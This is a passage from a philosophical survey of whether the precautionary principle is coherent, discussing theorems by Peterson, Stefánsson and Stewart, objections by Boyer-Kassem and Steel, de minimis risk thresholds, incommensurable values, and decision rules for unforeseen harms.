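A less arbitrary way to vary the limit is to tie it to the people at risk. If the two chemicals threatened the water of different towns, no resident would face more than a 0.7% risk from the replacements, and a regulator who limited each person's risk to 1% could approve both. This seems a reasonable policy for local harms. It doesn't help when the same people face both risks, and across many towns it can allow a near-certainty that at least one will suffer.

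### When a committee decides

In *Comment*, Boyer-Kassem (2019) uses judgement aggregation theory to challenge the scope of Stefánsson's results. This field studies how a group should combine its members' opinions on connected questions into a consistent set. List and Pettit modelled the problem as a function from the members' sets of judgements to a collective set, and proved that several conditions on such a function are incompatible (Mongin 2018, *Judgment Aggregation*).

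A committee can produce the pattern in the chemicals case without a precautionary rule. Suppose three experts each think the pair of replacements is acceptable if and only if each replacement is acceptable on its own.

| | Wheat replacement | Potato replacement | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | accept | accept | accept |
| Second expert | accept | reject | reject |
| Third expert | reject | accept | reject |
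| Majority | accept | accept | reject |

Each expert is consistent, but the majority accepts each replacement on its own and rejects the two together. So when a public body approves things one by one that it would refuse together, the cause may be the way it votes. This limits what we can infer from how real regulators behave.

But it doesn't refute Proposition 2, which concerns the ranking of a single "social planner". Stefánsson asks what rule such a planner should follow, and he could treat the committee's verdicts as a reason to change its procedure. In *Scientific expertise and risk aggregation*, Boyer-Kassem himself argues that majority rule, which expert panels often use, has significant drawbacks. He models the disagreements that remain after deliberation as differences in how large experts think a risk is, or in how much risk they find acceptable.

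### Ignoring very small risks

A regulator might hope to avoid the problem by setting the limit so low that she can ignore any risk below it. This is the *de minimis* principle, which the difference version already uses for negligible risks. Some of its advocates measure smallness by probability alone, and others by probability multiplied by severity. Ignoring a risk differs from accepting it. A patient who accepts a high risk of side effects because a medicine is valuable has still taken the risk into account.

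Proposition 2 still applies if the limit is lowered. Stefánsson says it holds even when the limit only separates negligible risks from the rest. Two negligible risks can add up to one that isn't negligible. In *Against the De Minimis Principle*, Lundgren and Stefánsson (2020) develop this into a general argument against the principle.

Peterson criticized earlier ways to separate acceptable risks from unacceptable ones. One proposal was to ignore a human-made risk if it is no greater than the natural risk of the same type, but radon occurs naturally and is dangerous. Another was to ignore risks whose effects science can't detect. Hansson had considered three substances that each raise the probability of death by half a percentage point, from starting levels of about zero, 1% and 10%. Investigators could identify the victims of the first, but couldn't distinguish the effects of the third from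 random variation, although the added risk is the same. Peterson also thought any exact limit, such as one in a million, was arbitrary. He preferred a vague limit, with some risks clearly below it and others clearly above.

Lundgren and Stefánsson reply that even a vague limit must depend on how many people are at risk. In a world of 10<sup>20</sup> people, a lifetime risk of one in a trillion would kill about 100 million, though Peterson assumed nobody would doubt that such a risk is negligible.

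Once the limit depends on the population, the regulator has to decide which population to consider. Suppose she may ignore a one-in-a-million risk of death if it affects at most 1,000 people. A new chemical imposes that risk on 10 million people, who live in 10,000 towns of 1,000. She may ignore the risk in each town considered separately. Across the country, though, about ten people will die, and the chance that at least one will is more than 99.99%. Lundgren and Stefánsson think nobody should treat a practically certain death as negligible, so the regulator must apply the principle to the whole population. But she must then also consider future people and whatever other chemicals they will encounter, which no real regulator can do.

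This removes what may be the best reason for having the principle. Adler (2007), in *Why De Minimis?*, argued that fully rational policymakers would have no use for such cut-offs, and that only the limits of real policymakers could justify them. He thought these limits plausibly justify some cut-offs, but that it was unclear which ones. Lundgren and Stefánsson answer that a cut-off doesn't save much effort if its users must first work out their "total portfolio of risk". This objection seems too strong if it is meant to apply to every rule of thumb, since an agency could roughly estimate the total every few years and adjust its cut-off. But this defends a cut-off as an administrative shortcut, while Lundgren and Stefánsson are asking whether it belongs in a theory of how people should choose.

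Their remaining argument is against versions that ignore small risks completely. Suppose two paints for a playground are identical except that one could cause cancer in children with a very rare condition. A regulator who ignores that risk must rank the paints equally, although the safer one is never worse and sometimes better. Smith offers two replies in *In Defence of Normic De Minimis Expected Utility Theory*. The first accepts the verdict, since someone who may legitimately ignore a possibility may also treat the paints as equivalent. The second uses the ignored risks to break ties, which always excludes the worse paint. The second reply changes the rule very little and seems sufficient.

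Smith also explains why someone would want to ignore a risk they could easily include in a decision. Suppose a shopper is choosing between two grocery shops, and the route to one carries a slightly higher chance of hitting an envoy's car, which would disrupt urgent negotiations and lead to nuclear war. The probability is minute, but nuclear war is so bad that the risk, if included, could outweigh distance and prices. Smith thinks the choice should depend on distance and prices.

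On his theory, people may ignore abnormal risks, meaning those that would call for special explanation if they occurred, rather than improbable ones. Suppose a house has a one-in-20,000 chance of containing each of two types of asbestos, and so a one-in-10,000 chance of containing one or the other. If the owner may ignore any risk below one in 15,000, the owner may ignore each type but not asbestos in general. Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, objects to probability cut-offs because what they exclude depends on how someone divides up the possibilities. Abnormality doesn't accumulate as probability does, because finding one type or the other is only as abnormal as finding the less abnormal of the two.

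A regulator who used Smith's test could therefore consider chemicals separately. If each of 100 chemicals had passed such thorough safety testing that a poisoning by it would call for special explanation, a poisoning by any one of the 100 would also call for special explanation. The theory would then permit her to ignore the possibility of such a poisoning even if its probability were 50%, though it wouldn't require her to, since it also lets her maximise ordinary expected utility. Smith could reply that an event this likely can't be abnormal, but then abnormality would depend on the combined probability, and she would again have to consider the chemicals together.

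## Can a risk of catastrophe be offset by ordinary benefits?

The difference and threshold versions of precaution lead to contradictions only when someone accepts a higher risk of catastrophe in return for ordinary benefits. Peterson's Archimedean condition requires such trades, and so do the weaker conditions Stefánsson replaced it with. An advocate of precaution who refuses them can ignore all the theorems except Peterson's first, which concerns PP(α).

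Boyer-Kassem thinks the condition needs particular scrutiny because it isn't part of standard decision theory and no defender of precaution had proposed it. Stewart compares it in spirit to a well-known condition, continuity, in John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility. Under continuity, if one outcome is better than a second, and the second is better than a third, then some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the second. For example, if getting an ice cream is better than not getting one, and both are better than being killed by a bus, continuity implies that the ice cream is worth some very small chance of death. Anyone who crosses a busy road to buy an ice cream seems to accept such a risk.

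### Exact offsets and rough categories

Peterson's original condition requires a change in the likelihood of catastrophe to exactly offset a change in ordinary prospects. Steel argues in his 2015 book, *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, that this makes no sense when people have only qualitative information. He imagines someone who can rate outcomes only as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and can rate possibilities only as backed by strong evidence, some evidence or minimal evidence, or as merely possible.

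Suppose a new policy makes an excellent outcome more credible relative to a good one. Steel thinks it would be arbitrary to say exactly how much more credible a catastrophe would have to become, relative to a poor outcome, to cancel that advantage. The decision-maker lacks the numerical information needed to work this out: whether an excellent outcome is twice or three times as good as a good one, how much worse a catastrophe is than a poor outcome, and how far apart the grades of evidence are.

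Boyer-Kassem suggests Peterson could reply that the proof requires only that offsetting changes exist, not that the person applying precaution knows what they are. Someone better informed could have finer estimates of likelihood and might reach finer judgements of value through introspection. Steel would then have to claim that finer estimates make no sense even in theory. Boyer-Kassem thinks that claim may be true in some cases but is false in many interesting ones.

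This reply is more convincing for likelihoods than for values. Engineers can study a dam to better estimate how likely it is to fail, but it is unclear what anyone could study to find out exactly how many good harvests are worth one extinct species. As Stewart points out, people may have no determinate values at all, rather than having values they can't identify by introspection.

Stefánsson avoids the problem by using Weak Archimedes, which doesn't require the offset to be exact. He argues that even people who have no numbers to work with can be sure that some such trade is at least good enough. Stewart agrees that Steel's focus on exact offsetting is "something of a red herring", because the contradiction doesn't depend on exactness.

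Steel's objection to exactness therefore doesn't save precaution, but his rough categories may help its advocates in another way. With precise probabilities, someone who refuses every increase from a given level of risk must refuse even an increase of 0.001 percentage points. On Steel's scale, the smallest increase from "some evidence" is the jump to "strong evidence". A regulator could accept a move from minimal evidence of catastrophe to some evidence in return for ordinary benefits, but refuse a move to strong evidence whatever the benefits. She would violate Weak Archimedes, because she accepts no increase from "some evidence" that she can express on the scale, yet her policy looks quite moderate.

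Her defence fails if her categories contain finer differences. A new study might strengthen the evidence a little without making it strong, and she would then have to say whether any benefit could justify that smaller increase. Such differences usually exist, so Boyer-Kassem's point about better-informed people is stronger here than it was against Steel's original objection.

### Does the condition beg the question?

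Boyer-Kassem's own objection applies even to someone with perfect information. He argues that precaution is based on the idea that catastrophes are different in kind from ordinary outcomes, typically because they are irreversible. His examples are human deaths, extinct species, nuclear accidents and global warming. He counts a change as irreversible if people couldn't undo it within a period that matters to human life. If no ordinary benefit can make up for such outcomes, they are incommensurable with ordinary goods. The Archimedean condition assumes that catastrophes and ordinary goods are commensurable, so he isn't surprised that it conflicts with precaution.

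He also objects that the condition assumes a common scale for all outcomes. Cost-benefit analysts measure everything in dollars, but risk analysts usually use natural units such as the number of deaths. If it is unfair to balance an economic gain in one place against deaths in another, he argues, a decision framework shouldn't assume that people can compare the two.

The argument from fairness seems weaker, because fairness depends on who gains and who loses. The unfairness disappears when the same people face the risk and receive the benefit, as when villagers live below a dam and drink its water. Someone may also be able to compare two outcomes and still think it wrong to impose the worse one on strangers to achieve the better one.

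In *Yes, The Precautionary Principle Is Incoherent*, Peterson (2017) replied that he could deal with each of Boyer-Kassem's objections, but called the one about value commensurability "arguably his most important concern". He accepted that the intuition behind the Archimedean condition is "at odds with the precautionary principle". He thought someone could construct a similar theorem for outcomes with incomparable values once we knew how such values should guide rational choice.

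In his rejoinder, Boyer-Kassem takes Peterson to have conceded the main point. Precaution is meant to compete with or replace cost-benefit analysis for some problems, so its advocates needn't accept a condition that makes sense within cost-benefit analysis. He thinks the theorem only clarifies where precaution departs from traditional decision theory. In his view, whether to accept the Archimedean condition depends on "how one values different kinds of outcomes", and people can accept or reject it without being irrational.

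He has a good case that the condition is less secure than transitivity. The dam agency's rule of sorting acts into three-point bands of risk gives a complete and transitive ranking, although no ordinary benefit can justify moving to a higher band. An agency that follows it can't lose money through a cycle of trades, as an agency with cyclical preferences might, so someone who objects to the bands has to object to the values behind them.

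But a conflict between two intuitions doesn't show that Peterson begged the question, since any valid argument against a principle has premises that together exclude it. The charge depends on whether people have a reason to accept the Archimedean condition before they consider the precautionary principle. Stewart quotes the philosopher Jan Sprenger, who calls the idea of trading probability against harm "deeply entrenched" in theories of rational choice. That gives people who want to replace those theories little reason to accept the condition, but they also make such trades in ordinary life. For instance, higher speed limits cause more deaths, yet few people want every limit set at the speed that would kill the fewest.

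If a human death counts as a catastrophe, as Boyer-Kassem's list suggests, most advocates of precaution accept a risk of catastrophe in exchange for ordinary benefits whenever they drive. They can reply that the cut-off for a catastrophe is far higher than one death. His pesticide example involves 1,000 deaths a year, which suggests that he would agree. But they then have to explain why benefits that can justify a higher risk of 100 deaths can't justify even a slightly higher risk of 1,000.

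### Values without exact equivalents

Stefánsson answers the objection by distinguishing two meanings of "incommensurable". On the account he considers most popular, for which he cites the philosopher Ruth Chang, there may be no fact about which is better for some amounts of two goods, and perhaps no amount of one is ever exactly as good as an amount of the other. But people can still compare other amounts. On a stronger account, no amount of one good can make up for a loss of the other.

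As an example, he supposes that we could measure the pleasure and freedom in a life on scales from 1 to 10. There may be no fact about whether a life with 4 of pleasure and 6 of freedom is better than one with 6 of pleasure and 4 of freedom. But a life with 10 of pleasure and 2 of freedom may be at least as good as one with 2 of pleasure and 3 of freedom, even though it is less free.

Stefánsson grants that if catastrophes and ordinary outcomes are incommensurable in the weaker sense, Peterson's original condition is false, because exact offsets typically won't exist. Weak Archimedes can still be true, since it requires only that some improvements be large enough. So the weaker kind of incommensurability doesn't protect the difference version from Stefánsson's proof.

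Boyer-Kassem seems to mean the stronger kind. He relies on Peterson's remark that people ought to avoid some outcomes even when the benefit of accepting the risk is "enormous". Stefánsson replies that the word is vague, so someone could agree with the remark and still think that a gigantic benefit would justify the risk. This is a fair point about the remark, but it doesn't show that any benefit would justify the risk, and an advocate of the principle can say that none would.

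### One unacceptable trade too many

Boyer-Kassem doubted that anyone could extend Peterson's second theorem to incommensurable outcomes, because doing so would require reformulating both the Archimedean condition and the requirement of a complete ranking. Stewart reformulates both conditions for choice functions, which don't have to rank acts.

His form of the difference version keeps the provisos about likelihood but covers only acts with exactly one catastrophic outcome each. It requires that neither catastrophe be more choiceworthy than the other, rather than that the two be equally bad. When these conditions hold and the two acts are the only options, the riskier act is not acceptable.

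His Archimedean condition requires just one pair of acts, X and Y, such that:

- X and Y have the same possible outcomes, none of them negligibly unlikely,
- exactly one of those outcomes is catastrophic,
- Y is sufficiently more likely than X to lead to it, and
- Y is nevertheless acceptable when X and Y are the only options.

Stewart's Theorem 2 states that these two conditions are inconsistent. To prove it, take the pair that the Archimedean condition supplies. Under that condition Y is acceptable, while under the difference version only X is:

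$$Y\in C(\{X,Y\}),\qquad\text{but}\qquad C(\{X,Y\})=\{X\}.$$

In the reservoir case, X could be Low, with a 4% chance of dam failure, and Y could be Full, with a 7% chance. If the agency counts three percentage points as a sufficient difference and finds Full acceptable, it violates the difference version. The proof doesn't assume transitivity, because it doesn't use a chain of small trades. It also doesn't assume dominance, a complete ranking, or any particular reason why Full is acceptable.

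### Choosing between incommensurable options

Theorem 2 applies to every choice function. To show that this includes the choices of people with incommensurable values, Stewart discusses path independence. A choice function is path-independent if someone can divide a menu into parts, pick the acceptable options from each part, then choose among those, and end up with the same options as if she had considered the whole menu at once. For any two menus S and T,

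$$C(S\cup T)=C\big(C(S)\cup C(T)\big).$$

The dam agency's earlier rule fails this test. The rule removes any level at least three points riskier than the safest one, then maximises expected utility. When the agency considers all four levels together, it picks High. If it first considers only Medium, High and Full, it picks Full, and then picks Low over Full. Whoever sets the order of discussion can therefore change the water level, which path independence would prevent.

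Mark Aizerman and Andrew Malishevski proved in 1981 that a path-independent choice function corresponds to a set of rankings, where an option is acceptable if it comes first in at least one, as in the spraying example. Stewart suggests treating each ranking as a permissible way to trade off values that lack a common scale. Suppose the agency recognises two rankings of the water levels, one that gives more weight to dam safety and puts Low first, and the other more weight to drought and puts Full first. If neither is the correct one, Low and Full are incommensurable, and the agency may choose either.

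This is a serious problem for the incommensurability defence, because the difference version requires Full to be unacceptable. The agency violates that version if any permissible ranking puts Full above Low. To follow it, the agency would have to rank Low above Full in every permissible ranking, and the two levels would then no longer be incommensurable. Precaution requires the agency to prioritise avoiding catastrophe, and that priority doesn't follow from the lack of a common scale.

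An advocate can avoid this by adopting Boyer-Kassem's stronger sense, in which no ordinary benefit makes up for a higher risk of catastrophe. But that already amounts to priority, so it needs its own defence. She could instead adopt the rule that people should choose the safer of two incommensurable options. That might be sensible, but it would allow the riskier option whenever every permissible ranking put it first, so it wouldn't guarantee the difference version.

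### A theorem or a disagreement?

The proof of Theorem 2 is short because its two conditions nearly contradict each other. Under the difference version, no sufficiently riskier act of a certain kind is acceptable, whereas Stewart's Archimedean condition requires that at least one such act is acceptable.

Stewart says he weakened the condition partly to make it harder to deny. Someone who denies it must hold that no such pair exists. But anyone who accepts the difference version already holds this, so the theorem alone gives her no new reason to change her mind. Stewart admits that his condition no longer really resembles an Archimedean condition, expects that Peterson's critics will still have replies, and hopes mainly to clarify what the dispute is about.

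The theorem shows that giving up transitivity, dominance or complete comparability cannot reconcile the difference version with even one trade of this size. For example, someone attracted to Temkin's view that betterness isn't transitive still has to decide whether Full is acceptable when Low is the only alternative.

But Stewart's premise is weaker than Stefánsson's in only some respects, although Stewart says in a note that his condition weakens Weak Archimedes too. It requires only one pair of acts, and the riskier act doesn't have to be at least as good as the safer one. However, the increase in risk has to be sufficient, while Stefánsson's formal condition allows it to be very small. The agency's rule with bands, for example, satisfies the formal version of Weak Archimedes but violates Stewart's condition because it never accepts an increase of three points.

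Stefánsson's chain of trades can supply the kind of pair that Stewart assumes. If each step up the reservoir is acceptable and betterness is transitive, Full is at least as good as Low. Theorem 2 is then in effect the last line of Stefánsson's proof. Persuading someone who doubts that any such pair exists requires the earlier lines, including transitivity and a minimum size for the steps.

An example might persuade someone who doubts that ordinary benefits can offset a greater risk of catastrophe. Suppose a blind patient can choose between two operations. One has a 5% risk of death and a 20% chance of restoring her sight, and the other has a 10% risk of death and an 85% chance of restoring it. If she survives but the operation fails, she remains blind. Many people would find the second operation acceptable, even if they thought that doubling the risk of death was a large enough increase for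 the precautionary principle to apply.

That is a strong example for choices about one's own life, but an advocate of the precautionary principle can say that a regulator who decides for millions of people should follow a stricter standard than a patient who decides for herself. Stefánsson observes that most people supported AI research despite warnings of catastrophe. This example does concern a decision that affects the public, but it is weaker evidence. It supplies a pair of the required kind only if the research makes catastrophe sufficiently more likely. And people who support the research because they don't believe the warnings haven't accepted a higher risk of catastrophe in exchange for its benefits.

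### The charge of absolutism

An advocate could reject every trade between catastrophic risk and ordinary benefits, and so avoid the theorems that depend on accepting one. Stefánsson calls this view absolutist and "too implausible to deserve serious discussion", though he admits he has little hope of convincing people who hold it. He notes that many defenders of precaution would also reject it, and quotes Steel's remark that defenders often dismiss absolutist readings as "unfair distortions".

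Suppose a country faces a 1% yearly risk of a devastating pandemic. Almost any money it spends on parks could instead reduce that risk slightly by paying for better disease surveillance. If no ordinary benefit can justify even a slightly higher risk, the country can't pay for a single park until the risk becomes negligible or more money would no longer reduce it. The difference version permits one park, because spending the price of one park on surveillance wouldn't reduce the risk enough to count, but it might still forbid the entire parks budget.

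Stefánsson leaves open whether someone can reject Weak Archimedes without being an absolutist. It seems that she can, because his formal condition requires that, whatever the present risk, some increase be acceptable in return for better ordinary prospects. To reject this, an advocate needs only one act from which she accepts no increase, and she can still accept many trades elsewhere. An agency with a 5% limit does this when it trades freely below the limit and refuses to exceed it. It isn't absolutist, although it has to explain why the limit is 5% rather than 5.1%.

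She can also argue that ordinary benefits are too small. Suppose that the best and worst ordinary outcomes differ by 100 units of utility, and that a catastrophe is 10,000 units below the worst ordinary outcome. Adding one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe then lowers expected utility by at least 0.01 × 10,000 = 100. Even if the riskier act replaced the worst ordinary outcome with the best one in every state without a catastrophe, this would raise expected utility by less than 100. Someone who maximises expected utility would therefore refuse to increase the risk by one point or more, whatever the ordinary benefits.

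If one point counts as a sufficient difference, she also follows the difference version. Yet she weighs catastrophe against everything else, and she accepts a 0.1-point increase in its risk whenever ordinary prospects improve by a little over 10 units. She stops accepting increases only when the remaining improvements are too small to outweigh them. This answers the charge of absolutism well, because she refuses on the basis of the size of the stakes and needs no special rule against trading.

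However, the answer requires a large gap between catastrophes and all the other outcomes at stake. If the cut-off is 1,000 deaths, an outcome with 999 deaths counts as ordinary, though it is almost as bad. Someone might reasonably accept a much higher chance of 1,000 deaths to make 999 deaths much less likely. The answer works better for comparing human extinction with a water shortage than for comparing outcomes just above and just below a cut-off.

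It also requires a limit on how large ordinary benefits can be. Some benefits, such as a medicine that would save a million lives a year, are so large that going without them would itself be a catastrophe. A regulator who turned down the medicine to avoid some other catastrophe would be choosing between two catastrophes, so the objection that she was ignoring ordinary benefits wouldn't apply.

Small benefits to very many people are harder for advocates of the precautionary principle to deal with. Saving everyone an hour a week for centuries might add up to an enormous total, though nobody would call going without it a catastrophe. If such totals have no upper limit, some total is large enough to justify an extra percentage point of risk of catastrophe. Advocates would have to deny that small benefits add up in this way, much as Temkin doubts that any number of years of mosquito bites would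 be worse than torture.

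## Do the formal statements capture what precaution means?

Someone can accept that these proofs are valid and still deny that they are about precaution, and Boyer-Kassem gives two reasons for doing so. He argues that the difference version, the rule in Peterson's second theorem, can favour an act that no cautious person would choose. He also argues that the theorems assume a list of possible outcomes, although people may need precaution most against harms nobody has thought of.

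### The leaking reactor

In Boyer-Kassem's example, a nuclear power plant is leaking and its security service doesn't know exactly what has gone wrong. The repair team can use procedure X or procedure Y. Each would stop the leak in some states and kill the team in others, and the team's death counts as a catastrophe. He only ranks the states by likelihood, but the example is easier to follow with numbers:

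| Act | State 1 (63%) | State 2 (12%) | States 3 to 7 (about 5% each, 25% in total) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | leak repaired | leak repaired | team dies |
| Y | leak repaired | team dies | leak repaired |

The chance that the team dies is 25% with X and 12% with Y. Nothing else differs, so the service should choose Y, whether it favours precaution or expected utility.

On Boyer-Kassem's reading of Peterson's formal statement, the difference version picks X. The service compares only the most likely catastrophe of each act, which is state 2 for Y, at 12%, and state 3 for X, at about 5%. Both catastrophes are equally bad, and neither is negligibly unlikely. If the service counts five percentage points as a sufficient difference, it must prefer X, even though X is about twice as likely overall to kill the team.

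Someone might object that the service can't add up likelihoods if it can only rank them. Boyer-Kassem answers that "sufficiently more likely" already assumes some measure of distance between likelihoods. He adds that verbal grades often stand for ranges of probability, as when the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "very unlikely" for anything up to 10%. The service may not need to add anything, since it could directly judge states 3 to 7 together to be more likely than state 2.

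Stefánsson replies that the service should merge the five states. Decision theorists who treat acts as functions from states to outcomes count two states as distinct only if some act has different outcomes in them. X kills the team in all five states and Y kills it in none, so the five count as one state with a probability of 25%. Under the difference version, the service then compares 25% with 12% and picks Y.

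Boyer-Kassem anticipated this reply. He says the five states may be physically different, for instance because a different device explodes in each, and that the choice shouldn't depend on which of two equivalent descriptions the service uses. The physical difference doesn't seem important, because each procedure has the same outcome whichever device explodes. His point about equivalent descriptions is better, but it is mainly an objection to the formal wording. In Peterson's informal wording, the question is which act is "more likely to give rise to a fatal outcome", and the natural way to answer it is to count every state in which the team dies. The service then picks Y under both descriptions.

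Counting every state doesn't remove the contradiction. The dam agency compared the total chance of dam failure at each water level, and its judgements still conflicted. Stefánsson's general proof depends on totals, because each step makes the catastrophe more likely by adding states in which it occurs. So Boyer-Kassem's claim that Peterson's theorem depends on focusing on a single catastrophe can't be true of Stefánsson's version if "single catastrophe" means a single state.

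### Acts with several possible catastrophes

Boyer-Kassem also suggests a variation in which the catastrophes differ. Suppose Y kills ten people in state 2, while X kills ten in state 3, 11 in state 4, and so on up to 14 in state 7. The service can't merge states 3 to 7, because their outcomes differ. The most likely catastrophe is ten deaths under both procedures, so the difference version again favours X. Yet the expected number of deaths is about 3 with X and 1.2 with Y.

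Stefánsson considers treating all of an act's catastrophes as one catastrophe of uncertain severity. This would give the right answer here, but he points out that it wouldn't distinguish between two acts with the same chance of catastrophe even if one risked far more deaths. He prefers to limit the difference version to acts with only one possible catastrophe each, and Stewart builds the same limit into his version. With this limit, the rule doesn't apply to the amended reactor case. The theorem still holds, because each water level at the dam has only one possible catastrophe.

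Boyer-Kassem conjectures that a better rule would consider how likely and how bad each of an act's possible catastrophes is, and would avoid the conflict with the other conditions on choice. He doesn't state such a rule, but the service could, for example, rank acts by expected deaths from catastrophes and use ordinary benefits only to break ties. It would then choose Y in both versions of the reactor case.

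However, this rule would require the dam agency to rank Low above Full, and no amount of extra water could make up for even a slightly higher risk. The rule therefore violates the Archimedean condition, as does any rule under which a more likely catastrophe always makes an act worse, whatever its benefits. Boyer-Kassem rejects that condition anyway, but he presents his objection to the difference version as sufficient by itself to defeat the theorem. The objection doesn't seem sufficient by itself unless the better rule lets ordinary benefits offset some risk of catastrophe.

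Few real decisions involve only one possible catastrophe. Medical experts who assess a vaccine want to know about kidney failures as well as heart failures, even if kidney failures are less likely. It may not be clear whether these are two catastrophes or one, since someone could describe both as the death of a patient. Stefánsson accepts that such descriptions can affect the verdict, and would apply the difference version only where intuitively just one catastrophe is at stake. Such cases are enough for the theorem, but regulators could seldom use a rule restricted to them.

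### Different ways of dividing the possibilities

Peterson replied that traditional decision theory also has cases where the choice depends on how someone formulates the problem. In his rejoinder, Boyer-Kassem objects that Peterson called the merged description of the reactor "better" without giving a reason. If some descriptions of a decision are better than others, he wants to know which ones and why.

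One case from Peterson's textbook is the principle of insufficient reason, which gives every state the same probability if there is no reason to think one more likely than another. If the security service knew nothing about the probabilities of its seven states, it would give each a probability of one in seven, so X would have a five-in-seven chance of killing the team and Y a one-in-seven chance. If it first merged states 3 to 7, only three states would remain, and each procedure would have a one-in-three chance. Boyer-Kassem takes this as a well-known problem with the principle, which its users can avoid only with a firm criterion for defining states. It is hard to see why the same problem should be excused in the difference version.

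Stefánsson's precedent is expected utility theory as the statistician Leonard Savage formulated it in 1954. Savage's formula uses the same state probabilities for every act, which can give the wrong answer if the act affects which state occurs. Suppose the security service recognises only two states, "the team dies" and "the team survives", and X is slightly cheaper than Y. X is then better in both states, so the formula favours X whatever their probabilities. With the original seven states, and values of −1,000 for the team's death and 1 for the money saved, X is worth −249 and Y is worth −120, so the formula favours Y.

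The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided this problem in *The Logic of Decision* (1965) by using the probability of each state given the act:

$$V(X)=\sum_s P(s\mid X)\,V(X\ \text{and}\ s)$$

Here $P(s\mid X)$ is the probability of state $s$ if the service chooses X, and $V(X\ \text{and}\ s)$ is the value of choosing X in that state. The probability that the team dies is 25% given X and 12% given Y, so even with only two states the formula gives −249 for X and −120 for Y. Dividing a state further never changes the result, because the value of an act in the undivided state is an average of its values in the smaller states, weighted by how likely each is given the act.

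Stefánsson concludes that we shouldn't expect a precautionary rule to be independent of how people divide the states when even Savage's theory isn't. But Savage's formula gives the same answer for the seven-state and merged versions of the reactor case, because the probabilities of the merged states add up. The formula goes wrong only when the states depend on the acts, and the usual remedy is to choose states that don't. The formal difference version, as Boyer-Kassem reads it, gives different answers for different divisions of the states even when the states are independent of the acts. So the comparison with Savage's theory isn't a good defense of the difference version, though counting the total chance of catastrophe fixes the problem.

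### Harms that nobody foresaw

The security service can only merge states it has listed. Stirling and Gee, in *Science, Precaution and Practice* (2002), classify decisions by how well people can define the possible outcomes and whether they have any basis for judging likelihoods. Boyer-Kassem reports that they think the precautionary principle has a decisive role under ignorance, when people can neither define the outcomes well nor judge their likelihoods, and must allow for surprises.

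Their examples include ozone depletion and the link between BSE, or mad cow disease, and a fatal brain disease in humans. A regulator assessing chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants in the 1950s might have been careful about every danger on her list, but damage to the ozone layer wouldn't have been on it. She therefore couldn't have ranked its likelihood or called it catastrophic.

The European Environment Agency drew a similar distinction in 2001. It classed ozone damage before 1974 as ignorance, and the use of antibiotics in animal feed since 1969 as uncertainty, because people knew this use might cause antibiotic resistance in humans but didn't know how likely that was. The first of the agency's 12 "late lessons" was to respond to ignorance as well as to uncertainty and risk.

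Terje Aven reserves the principle for what he calls scientific uncertainty, which Boyer-Kassem takes to mean that no accurate prediction model exists. Scientists might disagree, for example, about how an oil spill would affect fish. Boyer-Kassem thinks Aven would deny that a lack of probabilities is enough for the principle to apply. If so, Peterson has shown the principle to be incoherent only in cases where, on Aven's view, it doesn't apply.

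Peterson answered, as Boyer-Kassem quotes him, that his theorem makes no assumption "whatsoever about what the decisionmaker knows". It assumes only that someone could rank the outcomes and their likelihoods, typically after receiving more information. Boyer-Kassem accepts this for likelihoods, but he may have conceded too much. A ranking that scientists could make after discovering the danger to the ozone layer would not have helped the regulator in the 1950s. The discovery would also have ended the ignorance about that danger which, in Stirling and Gee's view, called for precaution.

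Stefánsson has a more direct reply, based on the planner considering solar geoengineering. He reads Aven as recognising a milder kind of scientific uncertainty, in which an accurate model exists but scientists are very unsure what numbers to put into it. He supposes that geoengineering's effect on global warming is uncertain in this way. The uncertainty about its overall effects is more severe, because nobody can list them all. The planner can still use general theories, incomplete models and expert opinion to judge whether the reduced risk of a climate catastrophe outweighs the added risk of unforeseen harm. Stefánsson agrees that such judgements deserve less weight than well-established frequencies, but thinks it would be unreasonable to ignore them.

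Stewart allows outcomes, like states, to be provisional and vague, so a regulator could add "some environmental disaster that nobody has described" to her list. But Stewart doubts that precaution has any interesting application unless people can specify the relevant outcomes at least roughly.

That entry may be enough to recreate the problem at the dam. Suppose the regulator must decide how many refrigerators may contain a new chemical. Each additional million supplies more households but makes an unforeseen disaster slightly more likely. She might accept every increase, and then find that the difference version forbids the last quantity because it is sufficiently riskier than the first. She can make these judgements without knowing what the disaster would be.

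But the difference version also requires the possible disasters to be equally bad, which is hard to judge when nobody has described them. A larger quantity of the chemical would probably also do more damage. So an advocate of precaution has some grounds to deny that the theorem applies to unforeseen harms, even if she can rank their likelihoods.

### An exact rule for surprises

Stefánsson concedes that his framework doesn't model conscious unawareness, in which people know they may have overlooked some possibilities. He thinks his results still matter, because nobody had yet formulated a plausible and precise rule for such situations, cautious or not. Dominitz and Manski (2026) have since proposed one in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*.

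They add a "residual state" to the listed states, for everything nobody has listed. Each state has a degree of membership between 0 and 1, which measures how far the decision-maker counts it among the possibilities. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, so she can raise the degree of the residual state without lowering the others. She doesn't know what her options would yield in that state, but she sets limits on how much worse one could be than the other.

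Suppose the regulator is choosing between a new refrigerant and a familiar one. There are two listed states, each with a degree of membership of 1. The new refrigerant is better by 30 in one and worse by 20 in the other, so it is ahead by 10 in total. She gives the residual state a degree of 0.2 and thinks the new refrigerant would be between 100 and 500 worse there. The possibility of a surprise then counts against it by at least 0.2 × 100 = 20, so she chooses the familiar refrigerant. In general, she chooses the familiar option if

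$$\mu(r)\,\delta_{\min}\;\geq\;\sum_s \mu(s)\,\big[w(\text{new},s)-w(\text{familiar},s)\big].$$

Here $\mu$ is the degree of membership, $r$ is the residual state, $w$ is how good an option is in a listed state, and $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest amount by which the new option could be worse in the residual state.

If she thought the difference in the residual state could be anything from 0 to 500, the surprise would count for between 0 and 100, and she couldn't choose between the refrigerants by this rule. Dominitz and Manski also adapt minimax regret, weighting each regret by the state's degree of membership. The largest weighted regret would be 100 for the new refrigerant and 30 for the familiar one, so she would choose the familiar one.

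Dominitz and Manski connect their proposal to the precautionary principle through a 2013 paper by the economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin. Grant and Quiggin argued that if most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of known risks alone will underestimate the costs of poorly understood options. Their argument gives a reason for precaution that doesn't depend on any particular catastrophe.

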